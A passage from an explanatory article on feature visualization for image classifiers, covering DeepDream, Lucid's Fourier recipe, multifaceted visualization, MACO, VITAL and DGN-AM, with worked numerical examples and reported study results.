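| Layers | inception_4c/output | mixed4 to mixed7, with more weight on deeper ones | mixed3 and mixed5 |
| Objective | sum of squared activations | weighted averages of squared activations | mean activation of each layer, added together |
| Octaves | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ratio between octaves | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Steps per octave | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Typical change per step, in gray levels | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
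| Fine detail of the photograph | added before each octave's steps | added after each octave's steps | not restored |

When the objective is the mean, every active neuron has the same weight. In the example of the bird and the dog, the gradient at the pixel would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the pixel would not change. Weak responses therefore have a better chance of surviving, which should produce a wider mix of patterns. But the three versions also differ in their layers and settings, so comparing their pictures would not isolate the effect of the objective.

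TensorFlow's tutorial also simplifies the octaves by enlarging the whole working image each time instead of storing the added detail separately. The smallest octave is 59% as wide as the photograph, and the code never restores the fine detail lost in that first reduction. The largest octave is 1.69 times as wide as the photograph, and the code shrinks the result back at the end. For comparison, the tutorial first runs 100 steps at a single size and describes the result as noisy, low in resolution and too uniform in the scale of its patterns.

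For very large images, the tutorial saves memory by splitting the picture into 512-pixel tiles and computing the gradient for one tile at a time. It also shifts the image at random before each computation, as jitter does, but here the purpose is to keep seams from showing between tiles.

### Guided dreams

DeepDream favours the same few patterns in picture after picture. To vary them, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* offers an objective that uses another image, called the guide. The code first runs the guide through the network and stores its activations at the chosen layer. In the example, the guide is a photograph of flowers and the layer is inception_3b/output, which has 480 channels, so the activations at each position form a list of 480 numbers.

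For each position in the picture being changed, the code multiplies its list, number by number, by the list at each position in the guide and adds up the products. It then uses the guide list with the largest total as the gradient.

Suppose there are only two channels. One position in the picture has activations of (3, 1), and the guide has two positions, with activations of (2, 0) and (1, 4). The totals are 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7, so the code picks (1, 4). The ascent then pushes the second channel much harder than the first, although the second is weaker in the picture. Ordinary DeepDream would have used (3, 1) and strengthened mostly the first channel, which was already stronger.

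A pattern's position in the guide does not matter, so the flowers' colors, textures and shapes appear wherever they match part of the picture. This changes the style of the result without training another network.

Mahendran and Vedaldi developed a related method, which they call caricaturization. It uses the layer's activations on the original photograph as fixed weights throughout the ascent. The first step pushes the neurons in the same proportions as DeepDream would. After that, DeepDream updates its weights as the image changes, so growing patterns gain influence. Because caricaturization keeps the original weights, its result more closely reflects what the layer detected in the photograph itself. The method also penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels.

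### The zoom loop

The finished picture can be the starting image for another run. Finally, the notebook repeats this 100 times and zooms in slightly after each run by cropping the image to the central 95% of its width and height and enlarging the crop to full size. The frames make a video in which new patterns keep emerging from the middle of the old ones.

The original photograph soon becomes irrelevant. After 29 zooms, the frame covers the central 23% of the photograph's width. By the last of the 100 frames, the whole picture comes from a patch about 6 pixels wide and less than 4 pixels high, which the network has altered in 4,000 steps. Some patterns still appear more often than others. The notebook compares them to basins of attraction, states that a process tends to reach from many different starting points.

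A user can also start the loop from random noise, as Mordvintsev and colleagues did for several images in their June post. The photographs in the training set are then the only ones that influence the picture.

The video on the page *Deep dreams*, made with Google's code, applies the loop to every layer of GoogLeNet in order. It starts from a photograph of the page's creator and runs 100 zooms on each layer. Each layer after the first starts from the previous layer's last frame, so its early frames mix the patterns of both layers, and its later frames are better evidence about that layer.

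### What the images look like

The layer determines how complex the patterns are. Low layers produce brush strokes and simple ornament, because they respond to edges and their orientations. For example, the notebook uses a part of block 3b with only 32 channels and compares the result to an impressionist painting. High layers produce eyes, faces, whole animals or buildings.

The training data determine which objects appear. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on animals, which turned clouds into creatures that combined parts of several species, including some they named Pig-Snail, Camel-Bird and Dog-Fish. For many of their other images they used a GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places, which produced buildings and landscapes. *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015), a recap written a month after the first post, lists users' comparisons of these networks with one trained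 on cars. It recommends training networks on new data as the best way to get more out of DeepDream.

Dogs are especially common in DeepDream images made with networks trained on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet's categories include many breeds. Szegedy and colleagues give Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs as an example of two categories that are hard to tell apart. A classifier needs detailed dog detectors to separate them, and DeepDream changes the picture to strengthen the responses of whichever detectors are active.

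The starting picture determines where objects appear and, to some extent, which objects appear. In the examples from the June post, horizons fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear among leaves. In each case, the photograph already contains something that resembles part of the object.

Most people used DeepDream to make pictures for their own sake. Within a month of the first post, several websites offered to process uploaded photographs, partly because the software was hard to install. A smaller number of people continued to use it to inspect networks. *TorchEsegeta* (2021), a toolkit for explaining image-based networks, includes DeepDream as a way to see what different layers have learned.

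### What an inspector can learn from it

The clearest use is to compare layers. If one layer turns a photograph into strokes and another fills it with faces, the patterns they detect differ in complexity. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the layers of VGG-M, a classifier similar to AlexNet, using caricatures of a red fox. The first layers only made the colors stronger. The second convolutional layer emphasized long, straight structures, the fourth emphasized round ones, and the fifth emphasized the fox's head. The final layers produced several fox heads, some in the background. Other photographs and a deeper network gave similar results.

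DeepDream can also show which patterns a layer responds to most strongly, but this takes more than one picture. A pagoda on the horizon may appear because the layer responds strongly to pagodas in general, or only because that horizon happened to suit one. If pagodas also appear in pictures of forests and in a zoom loop started from noise, the cause is probably the layer rather than the picture. The absence of pagodas is weaker evidence that the layer doesn't detect them. A layer may have excellent pagoda detectors and still never produce a pagoda, because its dog detectors respond more strongly and the pixels change to show dogs instead.

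Researchers make these judgements by eye, and Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the result as a qualitative sense of a layer's level of abstraction. *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams* replaces part of this judgement with measurements. It uses gradient ascent on an image to raise the activation of a neuron in a network that outlines tumors in CT scans of the liver, and plots how chosen features of the image change during the ascent. If a feature changes a lot as the activation rises, the neuron is probably sensitive to it. But the researcher has to choose the features in advance, so the plots can leave out a pattern that a person would notice in the picture.

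DeepDream cannot show which unit is responsible for a pattern, because its objective adds up the squares of all the activations in a layer. For the full-size photograph of clouds, inception_4c/output has 512 channels of 36 × 64 activations, about 1.2 million in all. A dog's face in the result may come from one channel that detects dog faces, or from separate channels for fur, snouts and eyes that happened to respond close together. The notebook suggests changing the objective to maximize only some of the activations. If the face still appears with the gradient set to zero for every channel except one, that channel is enough to produce it.

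## Optimizing pixels to activate a single channel

Olah and Mordvintsev, two of DeepDream's three creators, later changed its objective. In *Feature Visualization*, their 2017 paper with Schubert, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to maximize the activation of one channel. They released the code as Lucid, an open-source library.

Optimizing for a single channel, without starting from a photograph, made the technique much more useful for inspecting units. If a dog's face appears, something about it raises that channel's activation, because the objective includes no other channel and there is no photograph to supply the outline. The procedure is the same for every channel, and Olah and colleagues published pictures for all the channels in GoogLeNet.

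The objective can also be the sum of several channels' activations. Jointly optimizing a channel that responds to mosaics and one that responds to black-and-white images produced a black-and-white mosaic.

### The recipe

On its own, this objective produces noise, as any unconstrained search does. The 2017 recipe suppresses the noise by storing the image as a sum of waves and by altering it at random before each step:

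1. Start with random Fourier coefficients. Each describes the strength and position of one wave.
2. Multiply each coefficient by a fixed scale for its frequency, add up the waves, and convert the result to red, green and blue.
3. Pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16 pixels, resize it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop the padding.
4. Run the network forward to get the channel's activation, then backward to get a gradient for every coefficient.
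5. Update the coefficients with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number.

The search repeats steps 2 to 5 a total of 2,560 times.

In photographs, broad waves have far more energy than fine ones. The scales in step 2 compensate for this, so that all frequencies of a typical photograph have equal energy in the stored list. Suppose that strengthening a broad wave by 1 raises the activation by 1, and strengthening a fine wave by 1 raises it by 2. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels then adds twice as much of the fine wave as of the broad one. If the broad wave has a scale of 10 and the fine wave a scale of 1, the gradient for the broad wave's coefficient becomes 10, and a step along it changes the wave by 10 × 10 = 100. The fine wave still changes by 2, so the broad wave grows 50 times as fast. Adam evens out the gradients, which would bring this ratio closer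 to 10.

Color needs separate treatment because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition to get a matrix that turns independent numbers into correlated ones. If there were only red and green, with a correlation of 0.9, red would equal the first stored number, and green would equal 0.9 times the first plus 0.44 times the second. Changing the first number would then brighten or darken both colors, as usually happens in photographs.

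Step 3 extends DeepDream's jitter to other small changes. The search no longer maximizes f(x) but

the average of f(t(x)) over random transformations t.

Noise that depends on exact pixel positions has a low average.

### Changing the goal or changing the path

The transformations and the wave scaling both suppress noise. The transformations are a regularizer, like a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, so they change the objective and therefore which image is best. The wave scaling is a preconditioner. It changes only the direction and size of each step, so every image remains available and keeps the same activation.

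In symbols, let x = Tz, where z is the list of stored coefficients and T is the matrix that turns them into pixels. A gradient step on z changes the image by

(step size) × T × Tᵀ × (gradient of f at x),

where Tᵀ is the transpose of T. Ordinary ascent lacks the factor T × Tᵀ. If T is invertible, both kinds of ascent come to rest only where the gradient is zero, and those images are the same for both.

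For the four-pixel unit, a heavy penalty suppresses the stripes, but a preconditioner would only delay them, because the gradient pushes towards them at every step.

Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their wave scaling is only a preconditioner in practice. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the scaling just saves time. But when they turned off every other safeguard, the scaling still seemed to reduce high frequencies, possibly because the objective has many separate peaks and the path determines which one the search reaches. The search also stops after 2,560 steps, whether or not it has reached a peak. The finished picture therefore depends on the path and shouldn't be called the image that activates the channel most.

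### Several pictures of one channel

A single picture may show only one of the patterns that a channel responds to. Olah and colleagues therefore optimize several images together and reward differences between them. They borrowed the measure of difference from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. For each image, they compute a Gram matrix G with one entry for every pair of channels c and d in a layer:

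G(c, d) = sum of A(i, j, c) × A(i, j, d) over all i and j.

An entry is large when the two channels respond strongly in the same places. Let v_a be the list of all entries for image a. The diversity term is

D = − sum of (v_a · v_b) / (‖v_a‖ ‖v_b‖) over all pairs of different images a and b.

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if their entries have the same proportions and 0 if the lists are orthogonal. The search maximizes D together with the channel's activation.

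For example, a layer might have two channels and two positions. In one image, both channels have an activation of 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, so the Gram matrix has entries (4, 4, 4, 4). In another image, the first channel has an activation of 2 at the first position only, and the second channel has an activation of 2 at the second position only, so the entries are (4, 0, 0, 4). Each channel is equally active in both images, but the similarity between the matrices is 32/(8 × 5.66), or about 0.71, because the channels respond at the same position in one image and at different positions in the other. Moving a pattern to another part of the image leaves the matrix almost unchanged, so it earns no reward.

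The extra pictures can correct a wrong guess about what a channel detects. For one GoogLeNet channel, the single picture shows eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the channel responds mostly to fur. The photographs that activate the channel are broadly consistent with this, and one shows a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur.

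However, the reward for differences between images also causes artifacts. Unrelated details, such as eyes, can appear because they make the images less alike. The differences may also be unnatural. Images optimized for a channel that responds to balls show several types of ball, but they do not separate soccer balls cleanly from golf or tennis balls.

An earlier method takes its variety from real photographs, which form more natural groups. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used it on a classifier similar to AlexNet. To visualize a class, they

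1. ran its roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each;
2. compressed each list to 50 numbers and then to a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar photographs lie close together;
3. divided the map into 10 clusters;
4. averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel;
5. started activation maximization from each average instead of from noise.

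For the class "bell pepper", this produced a single red pepper, groups of yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. The pictures for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier and a storefront. These different kinds of image are the unit's facets. For units inside the network, the researchers clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but from the third layer on the pictures became increasingly varied.

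The starting image affects only the path of the search, so the search can leave the facet it started in. For one hidden unit, an average image that looked like a white photocopier and another that looked like a truck both led to a yellow dog. Starting from stuffed peppers produced whole peppers. The classifier may ignore the stuffing, or whole peppers may be easier for the search to reach, and we can't tell which from the picture. Researchers also choose the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures do not mean that a unit has ten facets. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues judged that the method had limited success.

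### Why newer networks are harder

The 2017 recipe works less well on deeper and newer classifiers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make pictures of all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. The pictures had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suspect that boosting the low frequencies no longer works when a model is very deep, and that fine patterns eventually appear in the pictures. This weakness is to be expected of a preconditioner, which can slow the growth of such patterns but not exclude them.

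Their own method, MACO, excludes them with a constraint. A Fourier coefficient has the form

z = r × e^(iφ),

where the magnitude r is the strength of the wave and the phase φ determines its position. MACO fixes every r at its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimizes only the phases. This halves the number of values to optimize. The idea comes from experiments on human vision, in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects.

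MACO also adds random noise to the pixels and randomly crops the image to a region that averages about 25% of the whole. Finally, it can make parts of the picture transparent where the gradient stayed small throughout the search.

Because of this constraint, MACO cannot produce images with an unusual mix of frequencies, even when a channel responds only to such images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing some features may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

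The researchers tested the method on 500 class pictures from each of three networks: a ResNet, a vision transformer and FlexiViT, a variant of the vision transformer. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. MACO's pictures were somewhat closer to photographs than the 2017 recipe's, with distances of 231 against 250 for FlexiViT, 242 against 258 for the vision transformer and 313 against 318 for the ResNet. The researchers also gave the pictures to six other classifiers. In all 18 comparisons, these classifiers recognized more of MACO's pictures than of the 2017 recipe's, by 11 to 70 percentage points.

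The fixed magnitudes are not enough on their own. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise on FlexiViT, the distance rose from about 210 to 325. The 2017 recipe without its transformations had a distance of 313. Removing the crops and noise also raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, so realism and activation conflicted in this test.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network does, using a task adapted from experiments by a group in Tübingen. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate a unit more. Some also saw pictures of the unit made with MACO or the 2017 recipe, and others saw none. In a pilot study, people without these pictures were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study,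 the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

The study recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance. Each person completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes in three networks. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high with MACO's pictures as with the 2017 recipe's, or 1.5 times as high when MACO's pictures had transparent areas. People did not do significantly better with the 2017 pictures than with no pictures. This is good evidence for MACO on class outputs such as "peacock" and "broccoli". The study did not test channels inside the network, which are much harder to guess from everyday knowledge.

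### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximizing activations. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs from that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 training-image patches that activate the unit most, with at most one per image.

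VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel has activations of (8, 6, 7, 5) at four positions in the generated image and (0, 8, 0, 0) in a photograph. VITAL matches the highest value with the highest, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, which gives targets of (8, 0, 0, 0). The loss is the mean squared difference, (0 + 36 + 49 + 25)/4 = 27.5. The photograph contains the pattern once and the generated image contains it four times, so lowering the loss removes the repetitions, which ordinary activation maximization would reward. With several references, VITAL averages their sorted lists before matching.

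For a unit inside the network, the reference patches may share a background unrelated to the unit. VITAL therefore uses an attribution method to calculate each activation's relevance to the unit, then multiplies the activation by that relevance. If a unit detects birds' beaks and the patches also contain grass, channels for grass are active but have little relevance, so the optimized image should not need to include grass.

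Görgün and colleagues checked how recognizable the class pictures are by having CLIP classify them. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP assigned to the correct class. DeepInversion, another method that uses activation statistics, does not work on vision transformers.

| Network | Photographs | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 |
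| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | not tested | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | not applicable | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | not applicable | 56.0 |

The "Fourier" pictures used MACO's crops and noise instead of Lucid's transformations. Comparing them with MACO's pictures therefore isolates the effect of fixing the magnitudes, which roughly doubled the score on most of the networks, but they are not a fair test of the 2017 recipe. VITAL's pictures were much closer to photographs than the Fourier or MACO pictures, and on ViT-L-16 they also scored higher than both.

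VITAL's FID scores were also better than those of MACO and the Fourier method on all five networks, by more than a factor of ten on two of them. DeepInversion scored better than VITAL on ResNet50 and DenseNet121. FID favours VITAL because it compares activation statistics, which VITAL is designed to match.

Participants in a 58-person study rated how well class pictures fit the class name, and how well pictures of inner units resembled the patches that activate those units most. VITAL's pictures received about ten times as many high ratings as those of the other methods. For inner units, this is partly because VITAL makes its pictures from the statistics of such patches. In a third task, participants described a picture in their own words, and a text model compared the description with the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, on a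 scale where 1 means identical.

For 90 units inside ResNet50, the researchers compared each unit's activation on generated images with its activation on the 50 photographs that activate it most. A VITAL image activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these photographs 56% of the time, against 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. This is surprising because the Fourier method and MACO maximize activation and VITAL does not. MACO's low score may come from optimizing small crops of the image, since the test uses the whole image.

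### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The same approach works for any quantity that has a gradient, including the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a simple autoencoder on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 computes just before its class scores. Each number is the average of one channel, and each feature is a weighted sum of these averages. Maximizing a feature therefore means maximizing a particular mixture of channels, much as with the black-and-white mosaic.

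Flovik starts from noise and adjusts the pixels directly, with penalties on large values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. Each step also shifts, resizes and rotates the image. For a feature that is most active on photographs of golf balls, the noise first turns into round shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. The network distinguishes only ten classes, one of which is "golf ball", so the picture mainly confirms what the photographs already suggested.

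Flovik obtained stronger evidence by changing the network, which can show that a classifier depends on a feature when a picture alone cannot. Flovik weakened the final layer's weights in proportion to their connection with a "church" feature. Accuracy on churches fell to nearly zero, and accuracy on other classes changed little.

### Tuning until the pictures look good

Researchers have often chosen the settings for these recipes by looking at the results. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* averages 15 photographs because this worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200, and its examples of hidden units were selected by hand. VITAL weights the layers differently for each network, using 100 for the last block of DenseNet121 and 0.1 for the last block of ViT-L-32. Olah and colleagues admit that differences in settings make it difficult to compare their own pictures fairly. Fel and colleagues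 say that reliance on such tricks has limited the use of feature visualization. A recipe tuned to produce recognizable objects may produce them even when a channel detects something else.

One defence is that researchers normally use the same recipe for all the channels in a network. If the same settings produce fur for one channel and balls for another, the difference must come from the channels. But the recipe could still bias every picture, for example towards smooth shapes.

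Fel and colleagues respond by reducing the number of settings. MACO has no penalty to weight against the activation, and it uses two transformations, compared with ten in their version of the 2017 recipe. They still had to choose the crop size and the amount of noise, and their tests show that both affect the pictures.

Measuring the results instead of judging them by eye only partly solves the problem, because most measures give higher scores to pictures that are realistic or easy to recognize. Görgün and colleagues give an example in which the more recognizable picture is less faithful to the classifier. When they applied relevance weights to the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the picture showed little more than the cap and its colors, which seem to be what the classifier uses. Without the weights, it showed a more complete mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between what people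 find easy to interpret and what the model does, and they left the weights out for their main class pictures.

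## DGN-AM: optimizing the input of an image generator

Making pictures both recognizable and faithful was already hard before MACO and VITAL. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, when they searched over the input of an image generator instead of the pixels of an image. Their method, DGN-AM (activation maximization with a deep generator network), keeps the weights of both the generator and the classifier fixed. It changes only the code that the generator turns into a picture, until the picture strongly activates the chosen unit.

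Earlier methods changed pixels directly and tended to draw a bell pepper as pieces of shiny green skin scattered across the image. Each extra piece raises the activation, and small changes to separate pixels rarely assemble the pieces into one pepper. One hypothesis was that classifiers learn only an object's distinctive colors and textures and ignore its overall shape.

Using a generator, Nguyen and colleagues produced images of whole objects in natural colors, such as a single table lamp in the middle of the picture. By their own comparison, these were the most realistic images that activation maximization had produced up to 2016. They concluded that the classifier had learned the overall structure of objects after all. That follows only if the structure came from the classifier and not from the generator, which several of their experiments address.

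### Training the generator

In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained the generator to reverse part of CaffeNet, a classifier that is a minor variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet's convolutional layers feed into a fully connected layer called fc6, which outputs 4,096 non-negative numbers. The generator learns to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their fc6 outputs. It passes the numbers through three fully connected layers, arranges the result in a 4 × 4 grid, and doubles the grid's width and height six times, to 256 × 256 pixels.

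The training had three objectives:

- The redrawn picture should match the photograph pixel by pixel.
- The two should also produce similar activations in CaffeNet's last pooling layer.
- A discriminator, which is another network that learns to tell redrawn pictures from photographs, should be unable to tell them apart.

The generator minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, one for each objective. The first two are sums of squared differences. The third is −log p, where p is the discriminator's estimated probability that the redrawn picture is a real photograph.

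On its own, the first objective favors blurry images. For example, an image might have black (0) and white (1) stripes. If the generator draws sharp stripes but shifts them sideways by one stripe, every pixel is wrong by 1. A plain gray image is wrong by only 0.5 at every pixel, so its squared error is a quarter as large. The fc6 numbers may not specify exactly where each detail was, in which case a generator trained only on pixels averages the possible positions.

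Dosovitskiy and Brox tried leaving out parts of the loss. Without the discriminator, the pictures were very noisy, because many unnatural images produce the same activations as a given photograph. Without the comparison of activations, the pictures were sharp but did not show the objects in the original. Leaving out the pixel objective did the least harm, though it caused artifacts at the borders and made training less stable.

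### The search

Nguyen and colleagues look for the code

y* = arg max [f(G(y)) − 0.005 × ‖y‖],

where G(y) is the picture that the generator draws from the code y, f is the activation of the chosen unit, and ‖y‖ is the code's L2 norm. The penalty is mild. A code whose 4,096 values were all 2 would have a norm of 2 × 64 = 128 and lose 0.64 from its score.

Starting from a random code, the search repeats these steps:

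1. Run the generator forward to draw a picture from the code.
2. Run the classifier forward on the picture to get the unit's activation.
3. Run the backward pass through the classifier to the picture, then on through the generator to the code.
4. Change the code along this gradient, minus the gradient of the penalty.
5. Clip each code value to the range from 0 to 3σ.

To find σ, the researchers ran the ImageNet validation photographs through CaffeNet and measured the standard deviation of each fc6 number. If a number has a standard deviation of 1.5, the search cannot push it above 4.5. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 never outputs a negative number.

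Clipping improved the pictures substantially, probably because the generator was trained only on codes from real photographs. Its output for very different codes is unpredictable. However, clipping limits each value separately, so it still allows combinations that no photograph would produce. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) describes a similar problem with other generators, where changing the code by ordinary gradient steps can lead away from realistic images.

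### What the generator filters out

By the chain rule, step 3 computes

gradient at the code = Jᵀ × (gradient of f at the picture).

The matrix J has one column for each code value, listing how fast every number in the picture changes as that value rises. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, work out the effect of this step on the picture. They study attacks that use the same kind of search to reconstruct a classifier's private training images. Leaving aside the penalty and the clipping, a small step changes the picture by approximately

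(step size) × J × Jᵀ × (gradient of f at the picture).

The formula for wave scaling in the 2017 recipe is the same, with T in place of J. Unlike J, however, an invertible T can produce any change to the pixels. An input image for CaffeNet has 154,587 numbers, about 38 times as many as an fc6 code, so the generator can't produce changes in most directions in pixel space. Multiplying the gradient by Jᵀ removes those directions, however much they would raise the activation.

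Suppose a generator draws only four pixels in a row. Its first code value sets the brightness of the left two, and its second sets the brightness of the right two. A unit has the weights (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), which are the sum of a broad contrast between left and right, (1, 1, −1, −1), and fine stripes, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The gradient with respect to the code is (1.5 + 0.5, −0.5 − 1.5) = (2, −2), so a step changes the picture in proportion to (2, 2, −2, −2). This brightens the left half and darkens the right half without adding stripes.

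The original four-pixel unit detects only the stripes. Its gradient at the code is (0, 0), so the search would never change the code. The generator removes a fine pattern whether it is noise or what the unit detects.

Peng and colleagues also give a rule for how much of a random direction in pixel space the generator preserves. With k code values and d numbers in the image, it keeps about √(k/d) of the direction's length. For an fc6 code, this is √(4,096/154,587), or about 0.16. The noise from an unconstrained search is not truly random, so the rule is only a rough guide to how much of that noise the generator suppresses.

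### Whole objects and repeated fragments

A generator can be built for any layer of CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues compared four generators, which took their codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Both fully connected layers produced coherent objects, and they judged fc6 the best by eye. The convolutional layers mostly produced repeated fragments.

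The fc6 generator works better for activation maximization, even though generators for lower layers redraw photographs more accurately. A code taken from a photograph already contains a consistent arrangement of parts, while activation maximization has to build the whole code from scratch. Each number in a convolutional code describes only a limited region of the image, so the search adjusts the regions more or less independently. If a red breast raises the "robin" logit, the search can add one in several places, and no single number determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Each fc6 number, by contrast, depends on the entire image. It can reflect the number, position and size of objects, so changing it alters distant parts of the picture together.

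Nguyen and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They also suggest that convolutional codes may be too large to optimize well. Size seems the weaker explanation for the fifth layer, at least if its code is the pooled activations that Dosovitskiy and Brox used. That code has 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 numbers, only 2.25 times as many as fc6.

### Does the picture show the unit or the generator?

To find out how much the generator contributes, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the usual ImageNet classes. The other 1,000 contained altered versions of the same photographs, with a different alteration for each classifier:

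- cutting each photograph into quarters and putting them back together in random order;
- swapping the color channels, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green;
- blurring each photograph.

They then used the original generator, which had not been trained on the altered photographs, to make pictures for the output units. For the normal classes, the pictures often showed whole objects with realistic colors and sharp detail. For the altered classes, they showed cut-up objects, swapped colors or washed-out detail, depending on the classifier.

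This is strong evidence that the generator does not impose whole objects, natural colors and sharpness on every picture. If it did, both halves of each classifier would have produced equally normal pictures. The two halves used the same generator and belonged to the same network, so the difference must come from what the units had learned.

However, the generator could still fill in features that do not affect a unit's activation. Photographs of a brambling (a small finch) differ from the altered versions only in that the latter are cut up, so the units for both classes had to detect whether the bird was whole. An ordinary classifier never has to make this distinction. If its "brambling" unit responds equally well to whole and cut-up birds, the generator may draw a whole one by default, and the picture will look the same as it would if the unit required a whole bird. The experiment therefore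 gives little support to the claim that an ordinary CaffeNet has learned the overall structure of objects.

The experiment also covered only output units, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye. The generator could draw all three alterations, so the results don't show what would happen with patterns it cannot draw. In a survey three years later, Nguyen and colleagues still listed as an open problem that a feature in a picture might come from the generator, the classifier or both.

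The generator might also contribute by copying photographs from its training set. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by comparing generated pictures with the most similar training photographs of the same class, measuring similarity both in pixels and in the activations of each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of copying.

### Why some pictures show only fur

Many of the pictures did not show a whole object. Those for dog classes often showed patches of fur, and one school bus was off to the side of the image. Either the method had failed to draw these objects properly, or the units had never learned a standard view of them.

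Nguyen and colleagues tested this with five classes whose pictures lacked a standard view: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. For each class, they moved the canonical photographs, such as those of a terrier standing on four legs, into a new class. They added altered copies of images to bring the new and remaining classes to about 1,300 images each, then trained a classifier on all 1,005 classes.

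Optimizing for the units for the new classes produced standard views, including an entire school bus with wheels and windows and a standing terrier. Optimizing for the units for the remaining photographs produced pictures much like the earlier ones. So for these classes, when a unit has learned to detect the standard view, the generator can draw that view and the search can find it.

As in the altered-class test, learning the distinction helped the classifier identify the new classes. These classes also contained few distinct photographs. Only 2% of the school bus images were canonical, or about 26 out of 1,300.

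The researchers also counted canonical photographs in the original classes, and the results mostly fit their explanation:

| Pictures usually not canonical | Canonical photographs | Pictures often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
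| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

Cups and joysticks have nearly the same share but are on opposite sides of the table, so something else must matter too, possibly how much the remaining photographs vary.

### Watching a classifier learn, and overlearn

The generator learned to reverse a well-trained CaffeNet, so it might have worked only for similar classifiers. To check, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet again, saved a copy every 10,000 iterations, and made pictures of the same units in each copy. Over roughly the first 200,000 iterations, the pictures went from blurry to clearer as accuracy rose.

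The series also showed what individual units were learning. In early copies, the picture for "swimming trunks" contained people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 iterations, it showed the clothing itself. This suggests that the classifier first relied on the usual background and only later on the object.

The researchers also overfitted two classifiers by training them on only part of ImageNet. These two fit their training photographs perfectly but did poorly on new ones. All three classifiers below received the same number of training updates.

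| Share of ImageNet used | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% | recognizable, but worse |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% | recognizable, but worse |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% | best |

The generator was the same throughout, so the differences in picture quality are further evidence that the classifier affects the pictures. But a good picture is weak evidence of a good classifier, because even a classifier that was wrong on about 80% of new photographs produced recognizable objects.

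Picture quality also does not indicate which classes a classifier handles well. In a well-trained CaffeNet, the pictures for the 15 classes with the lowest accuracy were about as good as those for the 15 with the highest. The researchers suggest that low accuracy often comes from near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Where it worked badly

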